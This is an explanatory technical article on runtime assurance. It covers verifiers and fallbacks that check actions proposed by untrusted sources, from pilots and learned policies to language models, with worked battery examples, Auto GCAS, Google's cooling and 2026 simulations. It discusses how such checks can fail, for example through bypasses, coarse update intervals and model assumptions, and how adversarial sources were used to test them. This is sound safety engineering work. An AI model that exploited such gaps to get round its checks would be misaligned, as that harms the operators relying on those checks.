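At $x = 8$ the highest allowed speed is 1, so a proposed speed of 3 becomes 1 and a proposed speed of 0.7 stays the same. If the source keeps proposing 3, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-0.5t}$ and never reaches zero.

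That calculation assumes the verifier corrects the speed continuously. If it held a speed of 1 for three seconds, the position would go from 8 to 11. In this example, the rule works with fixed intervals only if they last no more than two seconds.

It also assumes that the speed can change instantly. A vehicle at $x = 8$ with a speed of 3 and brakes that reduce its speed by 1 each second needs a distance of 4.5 to stop, but has only 2. The function $10 - x$ fails for this vehicle because it is still positive when a violation has become unavoidable. The designer must also subtract the braking distance. Finding a barrier function is therefore much the same problem as finding a recoverable set, which is easy when the state is a single position but can be very hard for a complicated machine.

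If the function is badly chosen, there may be no action that obeys the rule. Mehmood and colleagues criticise methods that correct proposals by optimisation because these methods can become unsafe if the optimisation has no solution at some step, or if the program fails to find one. In either case, Black-Box Simplex would still have its reserve plan.

### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced the predictive safety filter in 2021 for nonlinear systems under the control of learning algorithms. It corrects proposals too, but instead of relying on a barrier function it searches for a safe continuation at every step. If the source proposes $a$ in state $s_0$, the filter solves

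$$\min_{a_0, \ldots, a_{N-1}} |a_0 - a|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k), \quad s_N \in T$$

with every constraint satisfied along the way. The filter thus looks for a plan of $N$ actions that begins as close as possible to the proposal and ends in $T$, a set of states that engineers have already shown to be recoverable. The system executes $a_0$ and the filter solves the problem again at the next step.

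For the battery in hour 2, $T$ could be all states with at least 1 kWh at the start of hour 5. If the source proposes discharging 4 kWh, the best plan is to discharge 1, 2 and 2 kWh in hours 2, 3 and 4, so the battery discharges 1 kWh in hour 2. Because the filter searches over all three hours, nobody has to calculate the 5 kWh minimum for hour 3 beforehand.

The method's main attraction is that the set $T$ can be small and simple, such as the states in which a machine is at rest, and a longer plan lets the system move further from it. The disadvantage is that the filter has to solve an optimisation problem before every action, which takes longer as the plan gets longer. If the solver fails, the system can follow the rest of the previous plan and then switch to the known safe controller for $T$. When the model is uncertain, the filter has to leave a margin inside the constraints so that the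 real system stays within them.

The filter solves a similar problem to a forecast-based planner, but where the planner minimises cost, the filter minimises only the change to the proposed action.

### Shields

If the system has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can find all the safe actions in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed this for learning systems in 2018 and called the result a *shield*. The calculation models control as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment determines the response, such as the next hour's load. A state is safe if the controller has a winning strategy from it, meaning it can avoid a violation forever whatever the environment does.

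To solve the game for the battery, let the charge be a whole number from 1 to 10 kWh, and let the environment choose any load up to the maximum for each hour. The computer starts by assuming that every combination of hour and charge is safe, then repeatedly deletes those where some load leaves the controller without a good action:

- In the initial pass, it deletes charges of 1 and 2 kWh in hours 3 and 4, because the battery can't supply 2 kWh and keep 1.
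- In the next pass, it deletes 3 and 4 kWh in hour 3, because they lead to states that are no longer on the list. It deletes 1 and 2 kWh in hour 2 for the same reason.
- Then it deletes 3 and 4 kWh in hour 2. Another pass changes nothing, so the calculation ends.

The lowest remaining charges are 5, 5 and 3 kWh for hours 2, 3 and 4, the same as in the previous section. While the system runs, the shield only has to look up which actions lead to a state that is still on the list.

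Because the state can include a timer, shields can also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as requiring a pump to start within ten minutes of a valve opening. But the tables grow quickly. Six batteries with ten charge levels each have a million combinations for every hour. A real battery's charge isn't always a whole number of kilowatt-hours, so the model must round in the safe direction. If it treated 4.6 kWh as 5 at the start of hour 3, the shield would accept a state that leads to a violation.

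### Switch, correct or restrict the choice

These methods handle unsafe actions by switching to the fallback, correcting the proposed action, or removing unsafe actions before the source chooses. In hour 2 of the battery example, the source proposes discharging 4 kWh because electricity is expensive. If the verifier switches to the fallback, the battery discharges nothing and the house buys 4 kWh. If it corrects the action, the battery discharges 1 kWh and the house buys 3. If it limits the source to discharging 0 to 1 kWh, the source would presumably choose 1.

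Compared with switching, correcting saves 1 kWh at the highest price, but it leaves the battery with exactly the 5 kWh it needs for the next two hours, while the fallback leaves 6. With a correcting verifier, a source that constantly proposes too much will keep the system at the edge of the recoverable set, where a small error in the model is enough to cause a violation. Designers can add a margin, as long as the resulting set still meets the premises of the proof.

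Choosing the nearest safe action also requires a meaningful measure of distance between actions. Charging power and speed have one, but if the options are to open a valve, close it or call an operator, there is no obvious way to say which two are closest. Switching and restricting work with any kind of action.

Giving the source the set of safe actions in advance lets it choose the best one for its own purposes. The verifier must then work out the whole set instead of checking one action, which is easy with a shield's table but may be impractical for a machine with many motors. It must still check the source's choice, because a language model given a list can reply with something that isn't on it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that give the learning system a list of safe actions and shields that replace an unsafe action after the system has chosen it.

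Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025) present an intermediate design in *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*. They compute an ellipsoid and its fallback together, allowing for disturbances. To avoid an abrupt switch, they mix the source's commands with the fallback's according to how far the system's state is from the edge of the ellipsoid.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the source propose again when its first proposal fails. The verifier returns the constraints that the proposal broke, and the fallback acts only if the second proposal also fails. The guarantee still holds because the verifier checks the second proposal the same way as the first. For a self-driving car whose fallback is to brake, this can avoid unnecessary stops. But the source must be able to use the feedback. The neural network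 that drove the car in their main experiments has no input for constraints, so they tested this feature separately with a different planner.

All of these methods need a model of the system, but they use it differently:

| Method | What engineers must know in advance | Work at each step | Response to an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with an ellipsoid | A linear model, linear constraints, a proven fallback | Calculate one score | Switch |
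| Black-Box Simplex | A model accurate enough for prediction, one safe plan to start with, a test for plans that are safe forever | Predict the result of a whole plan | Switch to the reserve plan |
| Control barrier function | The equations of motion, a function that marks the recoverable states | Solve a small optimisation problem | Correct |
| Predictive safety filter | A model with limits on its error, a small set of recoverable states | Search for a whole plan | Correct |
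| Shield | A finite model with every possible response of the environment | Look up a table | Restrict the choice, or correct |

### Proposals that arrive late or make no sense

The system needs an action at every step, even if the source has crashed. A simple solution is to prepare the safe action first, as Abdi and colleagues do, so that it is ready if the proposal is late.

Black-Box Simplex always has a reserve plan to follow. Mehmood and colleagues suggest giving both unverified controllers a time limit, and giving the verifier a default plan to check if nothing arrives. They also limit the verifier's time. If a check takes too long, the verifier abandons it and the system follows the reserve plan. A retry, as in Synergistic Simplex, has to fit into the same time limit. Mehmood and colleagues also recommend running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one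 of them doesn't affect the verifier.

If the system treats unreadable proposals as refusals, as in the design of Zhou and colleagues, they need no separate safety argument. A verifier that corrects actions needs one extra rule, because a proposal that isn't a number has no nearest safe action. In that case, the verifier can use the fallback's action. A shield that offers a list of actions can do the same if the source chooses none of them.

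### NASA's machine-checked version

Researchers at NASA have checked the Simplex argument with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Their model, described by Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, includes the machine's movement between measurements. The verifier monitors a switching condition. While the condition holds, the untrusted controller may act, and when a measurement shows that it no longer holds, the fallback takes over. Engineers who want to apply the general result to their own system have to prove three things:

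1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the switching condition holds or the system is in a state that the fallback can handle.
2. Whenever the untrusted controller acts under the monitor, the system stays safe. If the switching condition fails, the fallback can handle the state at that point.
3. From any state that the fallback can handle, it keeps the system safe for as long as it acts.

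Their example is a vehicle that starts at rest and must stop before it gets too close to a wall. Suppose it may travel at most 100 metres and can accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s². The fallback brakes at full strength. This stops the vehicle in time whenever it has travelled at most 50 metres and is moving at no more than about 14.1 m/s, because braking from that speed takes 50 metres.

The verifier has to switch to the fallback before the vehicle reaches those limits, because the vehicle may cross them just after a measurement and keep accelerating until the next one. Slagel and colleagues report that working through the proof was crucial for finding how far apart the measurements could be.

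This proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box, except that it assumes the controller's acceleration never exceeds the stated maximum. A learned policy could request more, but the engine couldn't deliver it, so the assumption is about the engine. If engineers fit a more powerful engine or weaker brakes, they have to prove the three conditions again.

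## Which control systems already work this way?

US fighter jets have flown with a verifier and a fallback since 2014, with a human pilot as the source of proposed actions. In 2018, Google let a learned model control the cooling in several of its data centres, with checks in two places. Two designs from 2026, one for a small power network and one for a local electricity market, have so far run only in simulation.

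### Auto GCAS: a human pilot as the source

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the pilot came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

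The fallback in Auto GCAS is always a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull. The verifier is software that combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. It doesn't check whether the pilot's commands are sensible. Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as an implicit form of Simplex, because the software keeps predicting during the flight whether the fallback would still clear the ground.

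In a steep dive, the answer depends mostly on how much height the aircraft loses while pulling out. If it flies at a constant speed $v$, dives at an angle $\gamma$ below the horizontal and pulls $n$ g, the loss is

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an incident from March 2021 that we can use to try this out. An F-22 was diving towards the Pacific at some 800 mph, with its nose 42 degrees down, when Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet. For a 5 g pull, the formula gives a loss of about 2,700 feet. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water, so it actually lost about 2,800. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to roll and assumes that the F-22 pulls as hard as the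 F-16. But the formula does give an idea of where the recoverable states end: in the same dive at 2,000 feet, the fallback could no longer have saved the aircraft.

Air Combat Command, the Air Force's command for combat aircraft, requires Auto GCAS to prevent ground collisions but activate only when necessary. Meeting both requirements is hard because fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, so a cautious verifier would interrupt them constantly. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, which leaves less room for errors in the map or the measured position.

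Pilots can also override the system, which breaks the safety proof's premise that the aircraft executes only admitted actions and fallback actions. The override is a *bypass*, a way for the source to affect the controlled system without passing the verifier. The designers presumably accepted it because the verifier can be wrong, and the pilot then has to correct the error.

The US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornets have the check but not the fallback. Their software warns the pilot of a likely collision with the ground and suggests how to avoid it, but a pilot who has fainted can't follow the suggestion. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy told Congress Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal accidents over the past two decades. In November 2025 the Navy began looking for companies to supply Auto GCAS, and according to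 Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, it will now begin installing it.

### How many aircraft has it saved?

The latest Air Force count, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. Lockheed Martin also reports 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots on board, but accepts only one of the three F-22 cases. The total is therefore between 13 and 15 aircraft.

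Popular Science explains why counts of the F-22 system's saves differ. The F-22's verifier treats a minimum altitude set by the pilot as the ground, instead of using a terrain map. Lockheed Martin had too little data from this version for its usual analysis, so it relied on an internal Defense Department review, which confirmed only the Alaska case. The Air Force Safety Center reviewed the same three incidents and counted them all. One is a save only in a loose sense, because the fallback never acted. In that incident, in December 2016, a disoriented pilot over the Gulf of Mexico heard an alert and recovered the aircraft himself.

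Even the highest count, 15, is weak statistical evidence. It includes only successes, and to estimate a success rate we would also need to know how many aircraft crashed with Auto GCAS on board and working. If there were no such crashes, 15 successes in 15 emergencies would let us conclude with 95% confidence only that the system works in at least 82% of cases.

The developers' other evidence includes flight tests that began in 2009. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in ground collisions. This is an excellent result for a safety device, but it doesn't guarantee that no aircraft will hit the ground.

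A planned extension to prevent collisions between aircraft shows how much the verifier depends on its measurements. Terrain doesn't move, so the system can avoid it using a map and GPS, but another aircraft has to report its own position and speed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes successful flight tests of the extended system in 2017. The extension was then delayed because it lacked a data link that was fast, encrypted and suitable for normal operations. The algorithms and recovery manoeuvres were ready, but the trusted core also needed that link.

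### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google started with a system that only recommended changes to the cooling in its data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand, so people were the verifier. The operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get the energy savings without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controls the cooling directly.

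Every five minutes, the system does the following:

1. It sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The software discards actions it has low confidence in, checks the rest against a list of constraints from the operators, and picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
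4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a second set of constraints before executing it.

The confidence estimate is useful, but it comes from the source. A model that is confidently wrong passes this test, so a safety argument that has to hold for any source can't rely on it. The on-site check is the important one because it still works if something goes wrong in the cloud or on the way to the data centre.

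Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary rules for running the cooling plant then take over. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the job. The fighter jet's 5 g pull is a recovery controller and would be unsuitable for flying a whole mission. Google's rules are reversionary because they can run the cooling for as long as necessary, though less efficiently than the AI.

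Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, one of which switches the plant to a neutral state if the AI control system violates a constraint. This safeguard would never trigger in a system that met the premises of the safety proof, since no violation could occur. Google's engineers evidently expected that their checks might miss something, so they added a layer that reacts after a violation. They also kept the system within a narrower range of operation than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

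The company reports that those savings averaged around 30%. This figure measures the reduction in electricity used per unit of cooling compared with the period before AI control, so it applies to the cooling and not to the whole data centre. The improvement was 12% when autonomous control started and rose to about 30% over nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to the growing training data. A comparison with the past can't by itself separate the effect of the software from other changes at the same sites. The account also covers only the first months of operation and doesn't include the number of violations, refused actions or returns to the local rules, so it is better evidence about energy savings than about safety.

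### A safety layer for a DC microgrid

A microgrid is a small power network with its own generators, batteries and loads. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) describes a simulated microgrid in which all of these connect to a shared direct-current line, the bus. A dispatcher tells each device how much power to supply or absorb. The dispatcher can be any program, and the safety layer between it and the devices has access only to its power commands and how the devices respond.

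The commands can be correct on paper and still cause a violation, because some devices are slower than others. When the devices supply less power than the loads use, the bus voltage $V$ falls according to

$$C\,V\,\frac{dV}{dt} = P_{\text{supplied}} - P_{\text{used}}$$

where $C$ is the electrical capacitance of the bus. With the values in the simulation (60 millifarads and 3,000 volts), a shortfall of 1 megawatt lowers the voltage by 5% in less than three hundredths of a second. The battery needs about a second to complete most of a change in power, and the generator about five. If the dispatcher orders the generator to cover a new load, supply and demand will eventually match, but the voltage may have left its permitted range long before.

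To predict this, the layer needs a model of how fast each device responds, and manufacturers don't always reveal how their devices work inside. Zhou and Zhu put a filter in front of each device to pass commands on gradually, at a pace the device can follow with very little error. The device and its filter together then behave almost like the filter alone, and the designers know the filter's equation because they chose it. They can measure the remaining error by comparing the device's output with the filter's.

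The layer then corrects commands with control barrier functions. Ten times a second, it searches for the commands closest to the dispatcher's that keep the bus voltage and the charge of a supercapacitor within limits. A supercapacitor stores little energy but can release it quickly. The layer also tries to return both quantities to their normal values, but it may give this up when it has to. There is no separate fallback controller. As a last resort, the layer can disconnect loads, a step the optimisation penalises heavily. This protects the voltage, but the affected customers lose power.

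Zhou and Zhu tested the layer in four 15-second scenarios: a severe shortage of power, a swing from shortage to surplus, rapid fluctuations in solar and wind power, and a dispatcher that keeps draining an already low supercapacitor. Without the layer, the bus voltage broke its limit within 0.2 seconds in all four. With it, the voltage stayed within about 2% of the normal value, and the supercapacitor's charge stayed within its limits.

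The designers call the layer "algorithm-agnostic", but the simulations used preset commands, so no rule, planner or learned policy acted as the dispatcher. If the proof is right, it covers every dispatcher, so testing five of them would add little. Deliberately bad commands are also a harder test than sensible ones from a well-known algorithm. But the designers chose only four scenarios, which is a small sample, and a program that searched for the most damaging commands would have tested the layer more severely.

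The weaker points are the proof's assumptions. Model errors and network losses must stay within known bounds, and the optimisation must always have a solution, as it did in the simulations. The proof also treats the correction as continuous, but the simulated layer updates the commands every tenth of a second. By the arithmetic above, a sudden 1-megawatt shortfall just after an update would push the voltage out of the 5% range before the next update. The fluctuations in the tests were slower or smaller than that.

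### A gate in a simulated electricity market

Jadhav and More (2026), in *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, simulate a winter day in a Budapest neighbourhood where households trade electricity with each other. The system has two sources of actions, a language model at the upper level and learned trading programs at the lower level. Every six hours, the language model reads a summary of how heavily energy costs weigh on different households and sets minimum and maximum prices, a subsidy for poorer households and a carbon allowance. The trading programs work within these bounds, and only they control the households' batteries and bid in an hourly auction.

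The trades determine the power flowing into the network at each point, called the *injection*. A standard calculation then gives the resulting voltages and line loads. If a voltage would be more than 5% from its normal value, or a line would overheat, the gate multiplies all the injections by the same factor between 0 and 1, which it finds by bisection. If the full injections fail the check, the gate tries half. If half passes, it tries three quarters, and so on. Ten steps narrow the factor to within about a tenth of a percent. The method works as long as scaling down a permitted set of injections never makes it fail the check.

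There were no violations with the gate and 55 without it. Jadhav and More call the run without the gate "direct LLM control", which is misleading because removing the gate doesn't give the language model control over anything new. The trading programs still produced the injections, and we can't tell from the 55 violations whether the model's prices contributed to them.

Here too, keeping the network safe meant cutting back trades. The gate curtailed 128 bus-hours, where one bus-hour is one connection point curtailed for one hour. The standard test network in the simulation has 32 points with customers, so the gate may well have scaled back the whole neighbourhood in four separate hours. That would be typical of this method, since a single overloaded line reduces everybody's trades. A household that buys power has a negative injection, so scaling it back would mean delivering less electricity,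 which could leave a home without enough heating on a winter day. Scaling back only the households near the overloaded line would be fairer, but the gate would have to solve a harder problem.

This verifier only has to check the limits for the current hour, unlike the one in the battery example, which has to look ahead. The simulated voltages and line loads depend only on the current hour's injections, and the gate can always scale the next set of injections down as far as necessary, whatever happened before.

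We should expect zero violations, because the gate runs the same kind of calculation that defines a violation in the simulation. The result shows that the software works as designed. Whether it would protect a real network depends on how well the model matches the real lines and loads, and Jadhav and More advise against using the system before field trials.

A mechanism separate from the gate applies default prices and subsidies when the language model's answer is unusable. This happened in 18 of 20 recorded calls to one of the six models tested, a 27-billion-parameter model that used its whole output limit on reasoning and returned no readable policy. The network would have been equally safe with any prices.

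### Proven guarantees and engineering safeguards

| System | Source | Verifier | What acts instead | Results | Basis of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pilot | Predicted flight path against a terrain map (in the F-22, a fixed minimum altitude) | Roll and 5 g pull | 13 to 15 aircraft saved by 2022 | Flight tests and operating record |
| Google's cooling | Learned model | Constraints in the cloud and on site | On-site rules or a neutral state | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling, by Google's figures | Several layers of safeguards |
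| DC microgrid | Any dispatcher | Barrier conditions on voltage and charge | Nearest safe commands, if necessary with loads disconnected | Voltage within about 2% in four simulations | Proof for a model, under conditions |
| Energy market | Trading programs, within a language model's price bounds | Calculation of voltages and line loads | The same injections, scaled back | No violations, against 55 without the gate | True by construction in the simulated network |

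The two systems with a mathematical claim have never controlled real equipment. The two that have done so rest on tests, experience and overlapping safeguards. This is probably because real aircraft and buildings have many details that a model leaves out, so engineers add margins, alarms and override switches instead of relying on one theorem.

A proof covers every source and every sequence of proposals, but it applies only to a model of the machine. An operating record adds evidence about the real machine, including anything the engineers forgot to model, though only for situations that came up. The Auto GCAS record comes mostly from pilots who had fainted or become disoriented. None of them was trying to crash, so the record gives little evidence of how the system would handle a source that looks for gaps in the terrain map.

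Neither kind of evidence comes close to what civil aviation demands. Hobbs and colleagues cite a standard under which failures with the worst consequences must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can show this by counting saves or by flying, since 95% confidence would take around three billion hours without a failure. Engineers have to combine the two kinds of evidence. Hobbs and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which each component has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. For a system like Auto GCAS, engineers might assume that GPS is accurate to within a certain distance and the map to within a certain height. They could then prove that the predicted path clears the ground by some margin, and would have to confirm with flight tests that the aircraft follows that path.

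### A rule can be the source or the fallback

Hand-written rules are the fallback in Google's data centres, but they can also be the source of proposed actions. In the simulated energy market, Jadhav and More tried replacing the language model with a hand-written rule that lowers the highest price as inequality grows and raises the subsidy when more households fall behind with their bills. The gate checks the resulting trades exactly as it does when the language model sets the prices.

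Both rules are simple enough for anyone to read. Google can fall back on the first because operators have long run cooling plants with such rules and know how the plants behave under them. The second wasn't written to keep voltages within limits, and nobody has comparable evidence that it does. The ordinary battery rule is likewise a reasonable source of proposed actions, but it was a bad fallback on the evening with two difficult hours.

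A component belongs in the trusted core only if there is evidence that it can do its particular job there. This standard applies to both rules and neural networks, though the evidence is usually much harder to get for a large network. An untrusted component can still be more capable than a trusted one. An F-16 pilot has years of training and is far more capable than a fixed manoeuvre that can only roll and pull, but nobody can promise that the pilot will stay conscious, while engineers can test the manoeuvre repeatedly.

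People can also either propose actions or overrule them. A pilot proposes actions that the flight software can overrule, while Google's operators can overrule the company's control software. The override switch lets a pilot overrule the flight software too, so the same pilot can have both roles on one flight.

The evidence also covers only one version of the trusted core. After Auto GCAS had entered service on newer F-16s, Lockheed Martin and its partners tested it in flight again before fitting it to older ones, and again for the F-35. A different aircraft responds differently to the same commands, so the earlier tests didn't show whether the manoeuvre would work, but no new tests are needed when only the pilot changes.

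## What happened when rules, forecasts, learned policies and language models were put behind one verifier?

In simulations published as a preprint in June 2026, Zhou and colleagues varied only the source of proposed actions and kept the verifier and fallback the same. The sources were simple rules, a forecast, trained neural networks, six language models and several programs written to cause trouble. No run with the verifier in place contained a violation. The sources differed greatly in cost and in how much they reduced the fallback's work, and much of that reduction didn't require a language model.

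### How much of a draft the system executes

The source proposes a draft of several steps, four in most of the battery tests. Once the verifier has cut the draft off before the first unsafe step, the cost check keeps the longest beginning that is cheap enough. A beginning of $k$ steps passes if

$$g_k + \hat{V}(s_k) \le \hat{V}(s_0) + \tau\,|\hat{V}(s_0)|$$

Here $s_0$ is the current state, $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps, and $g_k$ is the cost of those steps. The function $\hat{V}(s)$ is the estimated cost of finishing the run from state $s$ if the fallback made every decision, and $\tau$ is the *tolerance*.

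The left side is therefore the estimated total if the source acts for $k$ steps and the fallback then takes over for good. The right side is the estimated total if the fallback takes over immediately, plus an allowance. Suppose the fallback would need €10 for the rest of the day and the tolerance is 0.04. The limit is then €10.40, and a four-step draft might look like this:

| Steps executed | Cost of these steps | Estimated cost of the rest | Total | Within €10.40? |
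|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.00 | €9.20 | €10.20 | yes |
| 2 | €2.30 | €8.30 | €10.60 | no |
| 3 | €3.10 | €7.20 | €10.30 | yes |
| 4 | €4.60 | €6.30 | €10.90 | no |

The system executes three steps. The second is wasteful, but the third is better than what the fallback would have done at that point and brings the total back under the limit. The source then writes a new draft.

A higher tolerance avoids more fallback computations but costs more money. In the battery tests, a tolerance of 0.01 avoided 46% of them, and the median regret (the extra cost compared with using the fallback throughout) was slightly below zero. At 0.04 the system avoided 60% with a regret of 0.6%, and at 0.12 it avoided 69% with a regret of 3.2%. At 0.20 it avoided 83%, but the regret rose to 20.7%. Regret can exceed the tolerance because each accepted stretch gets its own allowance. No violations occurred at any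 setting.

The cost estimate comes from a small neural network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the fallback's costs. When they left out the cost check and used a forecast as the source, the verifier admitted every draft, so the system never used the fallback. It broke no constraints, but it cost 44.5% more than the fallback would have. With the check and a tolerance of 0.04, the same source cost 0.6% more than the fallback.

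Cutting plans short is useful in itself. Zhou and colleagues trained another network to imitate the fallback. Regret was 2.3% when the system had to accept or reject each of the network's plans as a whole, and 0.8% when it could execute just the opening steps that passed the verifier. The second method still avoided 87% of the fallback computations.

### A battery and a set of power plants

The main task is to run a household battery for 24 hourly steps, using electricity consumption recorded in a real household. The fallback is a linear program, which finds the cheapest schedule when the costs and constraints are all linear. It makes a new schedule every hour and carries out only the first action. Each language model controlled 50 runs. The adversarial programs and one learned policy controlled 30 each, and most of the other comparisons used 100 runs.

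The second task is *unit commitment*, deciding which power plants should be on at each step. The plants that are on must together meet the demand, and each has a minimum and a maximum output. A plant that has just been switched on or off must stay that way for some time. These on-off choices make the problem much harder than the battery's. Each controller had 50 runs of 48 steps. Solving the fallback's optimisation problem took an average of 11 to 28 seconds per decision, depending on the set of runs.

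For the battery, the language model returns one number per hour, positive for discharging and negative for charging. For the power plants, the prompt lists which plants are on, their output limits and running costs, which must stay as they are for now, and the expected demand. The model must reply with the plants to switch on or off at each of the next steps, and is instructed to make the smallest change that still meets the demand.

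Nobody trained the models for either task. All six received the same battery prompt and always chose the most likely next token (a word or word fragment), so the same prompt should produce the same reply. Replies were limited to 1,500 tokens. Zhou and colleagues switched off the models' written reasoning where they could, which probably made the proposals worse. The parser read only the first structured list in each reply.

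### Violations and costs

The table compares how each source performs when it controls the battery directly and when it runs behind the verifier and the cost check. The number in each language model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Source | Direct runs with a violation | Runs with a violation behind the verifier | Direct regret | Regret behind the verifier |
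|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that always proposes forbidden actions | 100% | 0 | – | 0.0% |
| Adversary that always charges | 100% | 0 | – | 11.9% |
| Adversary that acts against the forecast | 100% | 0 | – | 4.2% |
| Random adversary | 100% | 0 | – | 11.4% |
| Learned policy (reinforcement learning) | 0 | 0 | 50.3% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 42.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 35.3% | 6.1% |
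| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 34.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0 | 0 | 36.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 0 | – | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | 0 | – | 3.2% |

The dashes stand for costs 20 to 250 times as high as the fallback's. No household could get a bill that large from using one battery, so the simulation presumably adds a large penalty for breaking a constraint.

Four of the six language models broke no constraint even when they controlled the battery directly, so the verifier made no difference to their safety. Their improvement in the last column is due to the cost check. The evidence that the verifier prevents violations comes from the two larger Gemma models and the adversaries.

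A direct record with no violations is also weak evidence that a model understands the task, because a source that never used the battery would also have one, as long as the grid connection could carry the household's whole load. The record was hard to predict from a model's size, since the largest model broke a constraint in nearly every run and the smallest in none.

Gemma-4-E4B has the worst record of the language models when it controls the battery directly, but the lowest regret behind the verifier. This makes sense because its proposals saved only 53% of the fallback computations, the smallest share of the six, so the fallback made more of the decisions. In the extreme case, the verifier rejected everything the first adversary proposed, and the cost was almost exactly the fallback's own. Low regret behind a verifier can therefore mean either that the source is good or that the system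 rarely used its proposals, and we need the share of computations saved to tell which.

### Better proposals save more work

Zhou and colleagues built an artificial source to vary only the quality of proposals. At each step, it proposes the fallback's action with probability $q$ and a random permitted action otherwise.

| $q$ | Fallback computations saved | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 3.1% |
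| 0.2 | 38% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.2% |

Better proposals save more computations and reduce performance less. Even quite poor drafts are useful. At $q = 0.6$, only 13% of four-step drafts consist entirely of deliberate copies of the fallback's actions, but the system still saved 63% of the computations. Many random actions evidently do little harm, and the system can keep the good beginning of a draft that goes wrong later.

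The six language models saved between 53% and 70%, with no clear relation to their size. Qwen3-8B saved slightly less than Qwen3-1.7B, although its regret was half as high. Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.06 between size and savings, but with only six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. They also report a perfect correlation between the length of the accepted beginnings and the savings. This is close to true by definition, because the fallback doesn't have to compute the steps that the system accepts.

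**A change of season.** A learned policy might do badly outside the season of its training data, as the winter-trained decision tree did in Ruddick's test home. Zhou and colleagues trained a network five times on data from one season and tested each version on the same 18 days from another, with a tolerance of 0.12. They compared these 90 runs with a forecast source on the same days.

| | Learned source | Forecast source |
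|---|---|---|
| Fallback computations saved | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Mean regret | −13.7% | −8.2% |
| Days cheaper than the fallback | 15 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The learned source did better on every measure. The difference in savings is clear, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 22 percentage points. The difference in regret is less certain, with an interval of 1 to 10 points, and a lead of 15 days to 12 would be weak evidence by itself.

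Both sources were cheaper on average than the trusted fallback, which has to be safe but doesn't have to be the cheapest controller. In the season the training data came from, the system beat the fallback only half the time, as we would expect if the two were equally good. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to committing to several steps at once, whereas the fallback makes a new plan every hour and looks only at its first step. The fallback may also plan worse in the new season, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

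### How much faster was the power-plant scheduling?

Avoiding fallback computations saves little time on the battery, because its linear program is fast. With a forecast as the source, the system ran 1.63 times as fast as the fallback alone. It reached 2.67 times only after Zhou and colleagues added an artificial delay of 0.2 seconds to each fallback computation. A language model would probably take longer to write its draft than the linear program takes to find a schedule.

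Saving time is more realistic when scheduling the power plants. Zhou and colleagues tried one language model on this task, Qwen3-8B, and compared it with a *hold rule*, which proposes leaving every plant as it is. In their main result, the language model made scheduling 2.96 times as fast, compared with 1.79 times for the hold rule.

The first number is the average of the runs' speedups, so short runs count as much as long ones. If one run shrinks from 10 minutes to 1 and another from 100 minutes to 50, the speedups are 10 and 2, which average 6, but the total time falls only from 110 minutes to 51, a speedup of about 2.2. The language model's speedup by total time was 2.02, so a few runs with very large speedups must have raised its average. The 95% interval for that average is also wide, from 2.01 to 4.31. For the hold rule, the speedup is 1.79 by either measure.

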